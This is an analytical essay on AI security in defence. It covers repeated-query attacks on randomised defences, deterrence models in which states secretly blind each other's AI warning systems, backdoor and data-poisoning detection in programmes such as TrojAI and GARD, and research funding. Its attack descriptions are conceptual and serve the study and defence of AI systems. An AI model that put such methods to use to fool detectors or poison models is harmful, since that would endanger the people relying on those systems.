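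An attacker can get past a randomised defence by submitting the same input until the defence fails. If the defence gives the right answer for an image with probability p on each try, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and 20 tries, that is about 36%. A fixed version of the same defence gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input doesn't help the attacker.

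This argument applies to a decoy, which needs to succeed only once, but not to a truck that has to escape detection every time a drone passes. With a random defence, each pass is another chance to detect the truck, while a fixed defence might miss it every time. Whether randomness helps a military therefore depends on what the enemy is trying to do.

Lucas and colleagues also compared three random defences with versions that used the same noise every time. Two did about equally well in both forms. The third had 88% robust accuracy with random noise but 67% with a single fixed pattern. It returned to 88% when it rotated through just three fixed patterns. Because those patterns are known, testers can repeat the test exactly.

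If a developer keeps the randomness, testers can run each attacked image many times, with recorded seeds, and report how often the detector was right on each image instead of a single overall score. Suppose two detectors both average 80%. One might be right 80% of the time on every image, while the other is always right on 80% of images and always wrong on the rest. An attacker who has 20 tries at each image and needs only one success would fool the first detector on about 99% of images and the second on 20%.

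## AI weaknesses, deterrence and escalation between states

Fooling an enemy's drones may help an army win a battle, but a government's secret ability to blind its enemy's missile-warning software could affect whether a war starts. The Defense Innovation Board was thinking about war and peace between states when it asked for research on "novel security aspects of AI", although the recommendation does not mention hidden technical flaws.

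Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Escalation is an increase in the violence or extent of a conflict. Strategic stability exists when no state has a strong reason to strike first, even in a crisis.

Many of the experts described in a RAND paper on AI and strategic stability worried that an enemy could subvert even a very capable AI system by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. The paper adds that beliefs about AI can matter as much as the technology. A capability that doesn't exist can still deter a state that believes in it, and a state that trusts a faulty system may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

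### Two states with a secret each

Suppose two rival states, Red and Blue, each use an AI model to search satellite and radar data for signs of an attack. Each has secretly found a way to make the other's model miss an attack for an hour. Either state could repair its model within days if it learned of the other's method. Neither knows that the other has such a method, but both suspect it.

Red has a good reason to hide its method. A state that parades a missile still has the missile afterwards, but if Red demonstrates its method, Blue will repair the flaw. Suppose a war that Red starts would cost it 80 units of damage, or 40 if it can blind Blue at the outset. The method has an 80% chance of working while it is secret and a 10% chance once Blue knows about it. Red's average cost is then

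0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80 = 48 if it keeps the secret

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 80 = 76 if it reveals the method

Red gains from revealing the method only if doing so makes war at least 37% less likely (1 − 48/76). Red could instead announce that it has a method without describing it. But Blue can't check the claim, and any state could make it, so the announcement might not deter anyone. Blue may then provoke a crisis that it would have avoided had it known how vulnerable it was.

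Both states would be safer if they exchanged methods and repaired both models. But if only Red discloses, it improves Blue's warning system and leaves its own open to attack. Even in an exchange, each state could hold back another method, and the other would have no way to find out.

### The incentive to strike early

A hidden flaw may not last. If Blue updates its model every month, and each update has a 10% chance of removing the flaw by accident, Red's method of exploiting it has a 53% chance of surviving six updates (0.9⁶). If Red's leaders think war is coming anyway, they have a reason to prefer fighting now, while the method still works. A crisis strengthens that reason, because Blue might switch to a reserve model at any moment.

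Red also has to consider that Blue might strike first. As before, Red suffers 40 units of damage if it strikes first and its method works, and 80 if the method fails. Suppose that it suffers 100 if Blue strikes first and successfully blinds Red, 90 if Blue's method fails, and nothing if neither side attacks. Let s be the chance that either side's method works, and q the chance that Blue will attack if Red waits. Striking costs Red 80 − 40s on average, and waiting costs q(90 + 10s). Red therefore does better by striking if

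q > (80 − 40s) / (90 + 10s)

| Chance that each method works | Red gains by striking if it thinks Blue's chance of attacking is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% | 40% |

Without the methods, striking first makes sense for Red only if it is almost certain that Blue will attack, but with perfect methods on both sides, a 40% chance is enough. Blue can do the same calculation, so Red also has to consider that Blue might attack only because it fears Red. The losses used in the formula are invented, and it leaves out law, morality and the chance that talks succeed. But as long as blinding the enemy reduces the losses from striking first, the methods lower the chance of attack at which striking first makes sense, whatever the exact numbers.

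### The incentive to distrust one's own warnings

Now suppose that Blue's leaders, in the middle of a crisis, think there is a 20% chance that Red is attacking at that moment. Their warning system shows nothing. When it works properly, it detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases where there is no attack. If the leaders trust it, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.25%

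If they think there is a 50% chance that Red would blind the system as part of an attack, the chance that the system misses one rises from 1% to 50.5%. The same empty screen then leaves a much higher chance of attack:

(0.2 × 0.505) / (0.2 × 0.505 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 11%

That is about 45 times as high, and the calculation is the same whether Red has a method or not. The suspicion alone removes much of the reassurance the system could have given Blue.

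An accidental breakdown could be even more dangerous, because it would look like the start of an attack. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems need to detect when they have moved outside their intended domain and, in some cases, should then ask a human operator for guidance or halt. Asking is the better choice for a warning system, because halting would leave Blue as blind as a successful attack would.

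Reproducibility could help Blue narrow down the cause. If Blue has kept the raw sensor data and a verified copy of the model, engineers can run the same data through the copy. If the copy detects something that the model in service missed, the fault is probably in the model or computer in service, though the fault could still be accidental. If both miss it, Red may have manipulated the sensor data, or the model may have an ordinary weakness. Engineers might not be able to finish this test in the few minutes before Blue's leaders had to decide.

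### Why hidden flaws might not lead to war

Uncertainty can also make leaders more cautious. Red can't safely test its method, and as the table shows, if it believes that both methods have only a 10% chance of working, it has almost as little reason to strike first as it would without them. If Blue doubts its warning system, it may move aircraft to safer bases, which makes a surprise attack less rewarding without requiring Blue to attack anyone.

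Blue may also have older radars with conventional software and people who watch the data directly. Red would have to deceive all of them. These backups help only if Blue maintains them, and if its staff still know how to use them and don't check only the areas the AI model flags.

A nuclear state may be able to retaliate even after a surprise attack, for example with missiles on submarines. Suppose Blue can, so that Red would suffer 95 units of damage even if it struck first while Blue's warning system was blind, and 100 if Blue struck first. Red would gain from striking only if it thought Blue was more than 95% likely to attack. Hidden flaws are therefore most dangerous where a country needs warning to be able to fight back, as when most of its aircraft are at a few bases.

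The benefit of keeping people in charge is uncertain. James Johnson, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, argues that AI decision support will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. On this view, a commander who formally makes the decision may still have handed over much of the judgement to the AI. But Johnson is predicting how people will use such tools, and a government could train its staff to question them.

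A state that fears losing its warning of an attack might also automate the order to retaliate. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites recent survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. An opponent may doubt that a president would order a nuclear attack, but an automated system could retaliate without that order. Reducing human control also makes a false alarm much more dangerous. The experiments measured how people judge such threats, not how governments respond to them.

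People can stop an automated system only if its designers made that possible. The Defense Innovation Board considered whether every military AI system should have a complete off switch. It noted that the Department of Defense already uses non-AI weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, so a stricter rule for AI might constrain the department. The board also called worries about AI systems that learn to disobey commands "not unreasonable", and worded its "Governable" principle as a compromise.

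### What simulations can show

Researchers cannot ethically start a crisis between real states to study it, so they use wargames, in which players act as leaders or commanders. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), RAND's wargame study of AI and autonomous systems, recommended more games at the operational (military campaigns) and strategic (national decisions) levels. It also called for deterrence theory to take AI into account, and for researchers to evaluate whether new systems, and new ways of using them, make escalation more likely. This is close to what the Board had requested a year earlier.

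Wong and colleagues also suggested learning from past cases in which autonomous systems mistakenly attacked friendly forces or civilians. As evidence, these accidents have an advantage over wargames because the people involved faced real danger. But most accidents are not crises between two governments, so they are better evidence about how machines fail than about how leaders respond.

A single wargame can't show whether a team escalated because of AI or because it had an aggressive player. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a better design, a series of crisis simulations that the think tank ran as a randomised controlled trial in early 2023. The players had at least 10 years of experience in national security, and the games varied what they knew about how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its national security institutions. With enough games, random assignment should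 spread aggressive players about evenly across the groups.

It can take many wargames to show whether knowing a rival's level of AI affects escalation. Suppose researchers run 12 games in which players know the rival's level of AI and 12 in which they don't, and players escalate in four of the first group and seven of the second. The difference is 25 percentage points, but its standard error is about 20 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Experienced players are hard to recruit for hundreds of games. They also know that nobody will die, so the fear that might make real leaders cautious or reckless is mostly missing.

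Researchers can run as many war games with language models as they can pay for. Payne had frontier AI models make the decisions in simulated nuclear crises, because earlier researchers could only theorise about how such systems would reason under that kind of pressure. The paper's full title indicates that he found their reasoning sophisticated, but governments would not necessarily make the same choices. The models have no population to protect, and they have presumably learned from a great deal of published writing about nuclear strategy, which they may partly repeat. In 2021, Payne argued that AI lacks the bodily and emotional basis of human judgement about war, and that this has both advantages and drawbacks.

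A study of language models is more useful for predicting what an AI adviser would recommend than what a president would do. Even then, its results apply only to the models tested. A new release might give different advice, so a government would have to repeat the study's games with the exact version it planned to use.

CSIS varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but the amount of AI a state uses does not determine how vulnerable it is. A state may use AI widely and safely, or use very little and depend on one system with a fatal flaw. A game designed around Red and Blue would randomly give some teams a secret way to blind the other side, tell some teams that the enemy might have one, and make some warning systems fail by accident. Researchers could then count how often each group struck first. If suspicion did not change how often teams struck first, the argument from distrust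 would be much weaker.

### What agreements could change

In 2024 the United States and China stated that humans should keep control of the use of nuclear weapons. A state that follows this principle can't leave a launch decision to a machine, which rules out one of the worst possible results of a false alarm, an automatic launch. But the state can still use AI to detect attacks, so a president who makes every nuclear decision personally may still rely on a detection system that an enemy has blinded.

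Many more governments take part in the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, most recently held in 2026. General principles may encourage states to test their systems properly, but Red and Blue could both endorse such principles without giving up their secret methods.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel would be most useful after an accident, for example if a drone crossed a border because its navigation failed. The drone's owner could quickly explain what had happened and share supporting data. The channel would help less if Blue's warning system stopped working, because Red would deny causing the failure whether or not it had.

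Red and Blue could also promise not to interfere with each other's warning systems. This might be one of the "positive-sum commitments between nations" that the Board wanted researchers to look for, and neither state would have to disclose a flaw to make it. The promise would be hard to verify, because a method for fooling a model may be a small computer file, which is harder for inspectors to count than missiles. It could still have some value, because a state that broke it would lose the excuse that it had only been testing its rival's defences.

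### What became of the Office of Net Assessment

One of the two offices the Board wanted to fund this research lost its staff in 2025. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reassign everyone in the Office of Net Assessment and cancel related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). The contracts mattered because the office often relied on outside researchers.

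The office was already small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), which credited it with anticipating China's military challenge decades in advance. That budget could have paid for a good series of wargames on AI, but the office also had to assess the rest of America's military position.

The Defense Department said from the start that it meant to rebuild the Office of Net Assessment. Bertuca (2025), in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, quotes the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying the new version would be "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". An encyclopedia article, *Office of Net Assessment*, reports that Hegseth later restored the office with a smaller budget. It cites an October 2025 Washington Post story whose headline describes the office as both restored and downgraded.

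The Department of Defense (2026) does not mention a restoration in its July 2026 list of key officials. It records that Hegseth abolished the office and the post of director, and it names no director after James Baker, who left on the day of the order. Both accounts may be true, because the head of a restored office could rank too low for the list. Either way, the office has less money and standing for the research than when the Board made its request.

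The department may also have expanded its work on disrupting enemy technology. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Reportedly Created Secret Tech Sabotage Unit in April* summarises a Politico report about a classified Technology Support Office, created in April 2026 from two programmes dating from 2023. Its reported methods include custom hacking software, interfering with suppliers, and tricking foreign militaries into installing faulty parts. A former official estimated that related contracts could exceed $1.5 billion. A department spokesman called the claims "simply not true", and the report does not mention AI as a specific target. If the account is accurate, the office's products would raise the same questions as Red's secret method, including whether the United States should reveal any of them and how a rival would react to an unexplained failure.

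## Which research has been proposed and funded, and what it produced

American defence and intelligence agencies have funded several research programmes on the technical side of AI security. The two best known, DARPA's GARD and the intelligence community's TrojAI, were public before the Defense Innovation Board made its requests in October 2019, so they did not result from those requests. Work on reproducibility has mostly produced tools and test rules.

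### What advisers proposed

In a January 2017 report on AI for the Department of Defense, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, observed that nobody can fully know how a network with millions of weights will respond to every possible input. It advised the department to help turn AI into an engineering discipline, with particular attention to "ilities" such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. This is close to a request for reproducibility research under another name, and it came almost three years before the Board's request.

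The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and Eric Schmidt also chaired, reported in March 2021. It concluded that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed", according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the Air Force study. The commission wanted every armed service to test AI throughout its life, from setting requirements to monitoring in the field.

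The National Academies committee endorsed this and made 18 other recommendations. Most concern management, such as appointing a senior official with authority over AI testing across the Air Force, but several concern security. The committee recommended that the Air Force set up an AI red team, test its systems against the threats the team finds, and spend money where private research leaves gaps. It also recommended funding research on the trade-off between a model's resistance to attack and its ordinary performance, which it found nobody understood even on standard datasets. Other recommendations were to extend the zero-trust policy to all Air Force AI and to pursue research that may help detect and limit the corruption of AI systems.

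A buyer needs to know that trade-off to choose between two detectors. Suppose detector A finds 95% of ordinary trucks but only 10% of trucks that an enemy has altered, while detector B finds 88% and 55%. If a share *a* of the trucks are altered, A finds (95 − 85*a*)% of all trucks and B finds (88 − 33*a*)%, so B is better when more than about 13% are altered. The army can estimate each detector's rate on ordinary trucks from stored images, but the rates on altered trucks are only upper bounds, and *a* depends on the enemy.

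None of the 18 recommendations is for research on reproducibility. The closest is a request for standard test protocols. The committee did write that testing AI needs much more investment than earlier kinds of testing, partly because those were "notoriously under-resourced".

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more specific. It proposed that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability (how people can understand a model's behaviour), control and adversarial robustness, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that works with AI companies. This proposal became AI Forge and is one of the few that can be traced to a budget.

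Britain announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with £8.22 million in initial government funding. Its partners include the NCSC and the defence ministry's science laboratory, so it is the closest foreign counterpart to the American security programmes. NATO's members revised their AI strategy in July 2024 and set a goal of creating a shared system for testing and verifying military AI. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments run joint military projects, published a white paper on trustworthy defence AI in 2025. The NATO and EU documents deal mainly with standards and common methods, and neither created a research programme on the scale of GARD.

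### The main American programmes

| Programme | Who pays | Dates | Published money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | 2020 to 2024 | Total unclear | Defences against deceptive inputs and poisoned data |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Launched 2019, final report 2026 | Total unclear | Detecting backdoors in finished models |
| Crowdsourced red-team pilots | The department's AI office | 2024 | Total unclear | Finding faults in language models |
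| Verification teams | DARPA | From 2016 | 3% to 8% of a biology programme | Repeating other laboratories' experiments |
| Juneberry | Software Engineering Institute | Early 2020s | Total unclear | Repeatable training and comparison of models |
| CLARA | DARPA | From 2026 | Total unclear | Combining learned models with logical proof |
| AI Forge | DARPA and NSF | From 2026 | $40 million | University research on interpretability, control and robustness |

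DARPA also pays for SABER, which attacks military machines outdoors and has published no results.

### GARD's defences and test tools

DARPA created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that would work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test them. Earlier defences had usually been designed to stop one known attack.

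GARD's clearest success is its test tools. One of them, Armory, runs an attack against a defence inside a container and takes all the settings from a file, so a second laboratory with the same file can repeat the evaluation. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free collection of attacks and defences that IBM had started. MITRE contributed more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, which let researchers test a defence on real camera images without printing their own patches.

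Google contributed a set of practice defences with known flaws. Researchers can try to break one, then compare their attempt with a worked solution. This is sensible training because many people who invent defences have reported high robust accuracy after testing them badly.

GARD did not achieve the guaranteed robustness in its name. In its research guide for AI Forge, published two years after GARD ended, DARPA again asks for the scientific foundations of robust AI, defences that hold up against new attacks, and a common way to measure them, which are roughly GARD's three original goals. The failure of 12 language-model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also suggests that the problem remained open, though GARD had worked mostly on images and other sensor data.

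### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, set up TrojAI to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor by inspecting a finished model, without having the training data or knowing the trigger.

NIST ran the tests as a series of competitions. In each round it prepared a large number of models, put backdoors in about half of them, and kept some of the models secret. Research teams submitted a detection program in a container. NIST's computers then ran it on the secret models, and the program had to give a probability p that each one contained a backdoor. One of the scores was the cross-entropy loss, which for a single model is

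−ln(p) if the model has a backdoor, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower scores are better. A program that always puts the chance of a backdoor at 50% scores 0.69. One that answers 90% scores 0.11 if the model has a backdoor but 2.30 if it is clean, so the measure penalizes confident mistakes. Later rounds moved from images to text, malware detectors, software that learns by trial and error, and large language models.

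IARPA's final report, published in 2026, describes two main methods of detecting backdoors. In weight analysis, a second program learns to distinguish the weights of clean models from those of models with backdoors. In trigger inversion, the tester searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many images, such as a yellow square that makes it label every truck as a bus.

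Both methods have limits that matter to an army. Weight analysis needs many example models, both clean and corrupted, that are similar to the one under suspicion. NIST supplied these to the teams, but an army that buys a detector from a contractor may have only one copy. Trigger inversion can raise false alarms because of "natural" trojans, the final report's term for patterns that make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them. A natural trojan is still a weakness, since an enemy who finds it can use it, but it is not evidence against the supplier.

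The competition also made detection look more useful than it would be in service, because half the models were bad. Suppose a detection program catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models. In the competition, a flagged model has a backdoor 90% of the time. If only 1% of the models that an army buys have backdoors, the figure is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8%

The army would then have to investigate about eleven clean models for every bad one. That may be acceptable for a few important systems, but it would not work as an automatic check on every system.

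TrojAI gave a fair picture of how hard it is to detect trojans in AI models. Its use of hidden test models and containers made the results unusually reproducible for security research, and NIST later released many of the models so that others could try new methods on them.

### Crowds of testers

In 2024 the department's AI office tried paying members of the public to find bias in language models. It then ran a larger pilot in military medicine with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular models on two possible uses, summarising a doctor's notes and answering medical questions. The office reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases when the pilot ended.

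The exercise produced about four findings per person, which shows that ordinary professionals can find problems quickly. Calculating how often the models fail would require the number of attempts, and a count of findings can include the same fault many times. A second group would probably produce a different list. The office planned to turn the findings into a more lasting product, a set of standard test questions that it could put to each new version of a model.

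### What reproducibility received

The best example of defence-funded reproducibility work is a DARPA biology programme. In 2016 DARPA told eight research groups that each would have an independent shadow team to reproduce its results. Marc Raphael and two colleagues described the arrangement in *Nature* in 2020. Each shadow team had three to five researchers, who visited the original laboratory and often hosted its staff in return. The work used 3% to 8% of the programme's funding. One team, unusually, needed microscope equipment worth $200,000.

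Raphael and colleagues judged the expense worthwhile, but they helped run the scheme. Every group had a shadow team, so there were no comparable projects without one to show how much worse the research would have been. The scheme does show that a defence agency can, at a modest price, make it a condition of a grant that an outside team repeats the work. Edward Raff's attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers suggest why the visits matter, since he succeeded far more often when the original authors answered his questions.

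In 2019 DARPA also began SCORE, a programme to estimate how far people can trust published findings in the social and behavioural sciences, partly by having teams repeat studies. Neither scheme was about whether a retrained AI model behaves like the previous version.

For machine learning, the department has mostly received software. One example is Juneberry, from the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the department funds. An engineer writes a file that lists the dataset, the type of model, the hyperparameters and the seed, and Juneberry trains the model and produces the test results. A colleague can rerun the file, or change one line and compare the outcomes. This prevents many of the small omissions, such as an unstated setting, that stopped Raff. Juneberry does not reduce the differences between builds, but it makes them easier to measure,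 because an engineer can train ten models with little more than ten seeds and enough computing time.

The department's AI office has also built a shared set of test tools, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. It gives models, datasets and tests a common format, so a test written for one contractor's vehicle detector can run on another's. One of its components extends the attack toolbox that GARD supported. GARD's research came into use this way because its researchers had published working code.

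### AI Forge's case for public money

DARPA launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026 with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA argues that military AI has to work where lives are at stake, act faster than people can supervise, connect to old equipment and pass strict certification. It claims that private companies leave these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

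The guide gives no figures for what companies spend on them. It relies on agreement among eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who attended a workshop in January 2026. They know the field, but all of them could gain from the programme, the companies through publicly funded research on their own products and the agencies through a research budget.

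DARPA does not expect to pay for the work indefinitely. It wants to take on the early risk and show which ideas are promising, so that companies have a reason to invest in them. Whether companies do invest will be fairly easy to check in a few years, if somebody records what they were already doing in 2026.

The guide lists 15 research challenges, five in each of its three areas, and DARPA intends to update them every six months. The five on robustness concern poisoned training data, attackers who adapt, groups of AI agents, systems that keep learning, and measurement.

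DARPA wants a provable limit on the influence of suspect examples in poisoned data. One simple way to get it is to divide 100,000 training images into 100 groups by a fixed rule, train a separate detector on each group, and combine their answers by vote. Ten poisoned images can corrupt at most ten detectors, so if the vote is 80 to 20 for "truck", they can at worst make it 70 to 30, and the answer is still "truck". But each detector learns from only 1,000 images and is therefore weaker, which was RAND's objection to splitting up training data. Research would have to find a way to provide the limit without weakening the detectors as much.

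The second challenge is an enemy who queries a system repeatedly and learns from its answers. DARPA expects the attacker to be another AI system that may send thousands of probes a second. It wants defences that detect the probing and respond to make attacks harder. This goal is more realistic than a perfect defence, and researchers could measure it by the number of tries an attack needs. Such defences offer less protection to a detector on a captured drone, because the enemy can switch off anything that monitors for probes.

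In the third challenge, an enemy has taken over one member of a group of AI agents and uses it to mislead the others. A possible defense is a rule that a group of five drones reports a truck only if three agree, so that one captured drone cannot invent a target. The rule works less well if all five run the same model, because a single decoy could fool them all.

DARPA's fourth challenge is the most debatable. In its guide, DARPA says that the benefits of continual (or online) learning outweigh the risks. It therefore asks researchers to make this learning secure, for example by distinguishing harmless changes in the data from deliberate ones and by removing the influence of bad data without completely retraining the model. But it is hard to see how anyone would detect staged images with correct labels, such as those of the painted buses. DARPA also states the benefits in one sentence and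 does not weigh them against the loss of test evidence when a model keeps changing.

The fifth challenge is to develop common measures of robustness that officials can rely on when they certify a system, including ways to turn a red team's discoveries into "standardized, repeatable evaluations". Of the guide's challenges, this one comes closest to combining the Board's two interests. But a repeatable test soon becomes a fixed test, and defences that do well against fixed attacks often fail against new ones. A useful standard would have to specify the attacker's knowledge, budget and number of tries, but leave the choice of attack open.

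Reproducibility appears in three of the 15 challenges but is not the subject of any. Besides the repeatable evaluations, DARPA mentions it for scientific results that AI systems produce, and lists "reproducible training pipelines" among several tools for tracing where a system's parts came from. That tracing is meant to let an official see exactly what is running, what has changed since the last version, and whether a person or an AI agent wrote each part. The last question is fairly new. If an agent wrote the training code, the team may need a record of the agent's version and instructions, as well as the code, to explain why the next version of the code is different.

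### How AI Forge spends its money

Universities lead all the projects. Riverside Research, a non-profit company, runs the competition, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website. In each round, a university may submit one five-page proposal on one challenge. A council of government sponsors and other members of the forum selects some proposals for a day of presentations and then chooses the winners. The winners have 12 months to do the work and finish with a demonstration. New rounds should follow about every six months.

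The DARPA manager in charge told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more (Marge, 2026, in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*). GovSignals reports that the first round's budget limit was $1.5 million, apparently for each project. Cloud computing is extra, which matters because a university could spend much of $1.5 million on training alone.

The Department of Defense gave a figure of $40 million for the whole AI Forge programme in a press release on 8 October 2026, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. The release covers a new agreement with NSF and lists AI Forge among the first areas of joint interest. It does not state which agency pays, over how many years, or whether the sum includes computing. It is more precise about a network of automated laboratories, to which the department is dedicating $200 million from the 2028 fiscal year. MeriTalk's *Pentagon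 Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* repeats the $40 million figure without further detail. The figure is genuine, but it comes from an announcement, not a record of spending.

At $1.5 million per project, $40 million would fund at most 26 projects, or fewer than two for each of the 15 challenges. In late August the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, according to GovSignals. DARPA's page mentioned no awards in late October. So far, AI Forge has produced a research agenda and attracted applicants.

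A year is enough time to build a new attack or a test tool, but it is short for the harder challenges. TrojAI ran for several years without solving backdoor detection. A good team could presumably apply again, but a new contest every year encourages teams to choose work that will make a good demonstration.

Winners should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which favours reproducibility because others will be able to run it. However, GovSignals notes that federally funded research centres can't take part. This wastes experience by excluding the Software Engineering Institute, which made Juneberry, although Carnegie Mellon itself is on the list.

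### CLARA and proofs about learned models

DARPA announced CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) in February 2026 (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). According to DARPA, companies build a large learned model first and attach a logical reasoning program afterwards, which gives weak assurance. CLARA's researchers are supposed to combine the two closely from the start, so that a system can learn flexibly and also prove how it reached a conclusion.

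Suppose a learned detector detects trucks and a logic program determines whether to alert a commander. The program might classify a group of vehicles as a military convoy only if it includes at least three trucks moving together and no ambulance. For every alert, the program can print the rules it used and the facts that satisfied them. An officer can check each step, which is impossible with a neural network's weights.

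However, the proof relies on the detector's labels being right. If yellow squares make the detector label three trucks as buses, the program will correctly prove from those labels that there is no convoy. CLARA could therefore make errors easier to trace and stop the reasoning part from behaving unpredictably, but it would not make the detector harder to fool.

The department supports similar work at universities. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project, led by Rutgers, to develop the mathematics for combining learned models with rules. It is funded by the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which the Board had wanted to use for a project on AI safety, security and robustness. The Rutgers project concerns reliability more than security, but five years suits basic research better than AI Forge's 12 months.

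### What Congress required

The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year became law in December 2025. Section 1512 gave the defence department 180 days to write a policy for securing its AI systems against threats such as adversarial attacks and data poisoning. Section 1513 requires the department to develop security requirements for the staff, supply chains and computers of companies that supply it with advanced AI. Section 1533 creates a team from across the department to set standards for assessing AI models.

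These sections require officials to write rules but don't fund research, though they could increase demand for it. A contractor that must show it has dealt with data poisoning needs a method for doing so, and TrojAI's results suggest that no dependable general one exists. Until one does, contractors may satisfy the rules with paperwork about how they handled the data. This paperwork helps somewhat against ordinary intruders but does little about images that the enemy has staged.

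### Whether companies already do the work

AI companies do much of the security research on language models. Anthropic helped run the 250-document poisoning experiment, staff from three leading companies worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, and Google DeepMind paid for the swarm of agents that attacked its own Gemini models. Companies also have a commercial reason to do this research, since a bank will not give an AI agent access to its accounts if any email can redirect the agent.

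The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that AI developers and charities jointly set up in late 2023 for research on advanced models. The fund is smaller than AI Forge, but its total excludes the companies' internal spending, which is likely far larger.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, whose organisation includes DARPA, said that AI companies have a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation. *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reported his statement four days after AI Forge began. His position is compatible with public funding if the companies pay to protect what they sell and the public pays for what only the military needs.

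By that standard, research on onboard target recognisers is the best candidate for public money. Companies do not lose customers when a painted pattern hides an artillery piece from a heat sensor, and few have the sensors, vehicles or secret images needed to study the problem. Carmakers face a related problem with road signs, but they do not have to plan for an enemy capturing a vehicle to copy its software.

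AI Forge only partly fits this argument, because its robustness challenges deal largely with foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots) and agents, where commercial research is already strongest. Some parts of the guide are clearly military, such as preventing an agent that works at several levels of secrecy from leaking information between them, but it hardly addresses paint, decoys or captured equipment. SABER covers some of these topics for now, with contracts worth less than a third of AI Forge's $40 million.

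A better argument for paying universities to study commercial models is that a company testing its own defence has an interest in the result, and the history of failed defences shows that outsiders find much more. On this view, the public is paying for an independent opinion, so it matters little whether the companies also spend a lot. The argument holds only if the outsiders are independent, which will be harder for universities that rely on the companies for models and computing.

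### More testing or more research

Research money could instead pay for tests of the systems that troops already use. Suppose $1.5 million pays for ten extra tests, one system in five has a serious hidden flaw, and a test finds such a flaw 70% of the time. The ten tests would then find 10 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.4 flaws on average.

Suppose the same sum would pay for a research project that raises the detection rate from 70% to 85% if it succeeds. If the military runs 300 tests over the following years, the better method finds 300 × 0.2 × 0.15 = 9 more flaws. The project is worth more than the extra tests if its chance of success is above 1.4/9, or about 16%. If the military runs only 60 tests, the better method finds 1.8 more flaws, and the project would need a 78% chance.

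The numbers are invented, but the value of better methods does depend on how many tests an organisation runs. They are worth little to one that seldom tests, and the department's operational test office has lost about half its staff. Extra tests also help now, while research may produce results only after the systems have left service. More testing is clearly the better purchase when a known method would find the flaw, as an independent test set finds most leakage. It does not help when no method works, as with backdoors in the supplier's data, because the extra tests would miss the flaw too.

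The National Academies committee asked for both, but it did not have to divide a budget between them. Its description of Air Force testing as ad hoc suggests that the more urgent need in 2023 was for people and routine procedures.

### The missing reproducibility programme

No American defence agency appears to have funded a programme comparable to GARD or TrojAI on the reproducibility of AI models. The subject may be a poor fit for agencies that look for dramatic advances. DARPA can ask for a defence that no attacker has beaten, but reducing the variation between models trained with the same recipe from two points to half a point is a modest goal, and much of the work is careful record-keeping. Companies also have reasons to reduce this variation, since failed training runs are expensive.

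Tools and rules may cover most of the need. A project that uses Juneberry, records its seeds and tests every new build has solved much of the practical problem without new science. The remaining problems are harder. One is predicting how much the next build will differ when each costs millions of dollars to train and only one or two exist to compare. A research programme on that question would help to decide how much retesting an updated model needs.

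A cheaper step would be to fund shadow teams to repeat other teams' work, as DARPA did in biology. AI Forge's published procedure ends with a demonstration to its council and has no stage in which another team repeats the result. At the 3% to 8% that DARPA spent on shadow teams in biology, repetition would cost $1.2 million to $3.2 million of the $40 million, the price of one or two projects. It might cost less than in biology because a shadow team can often start from the original code. For the robustness projects, the shadow team would also have to design new attacks, since rerunning the inventors' attacks would show little beyond whether they had calculated their results correctly.
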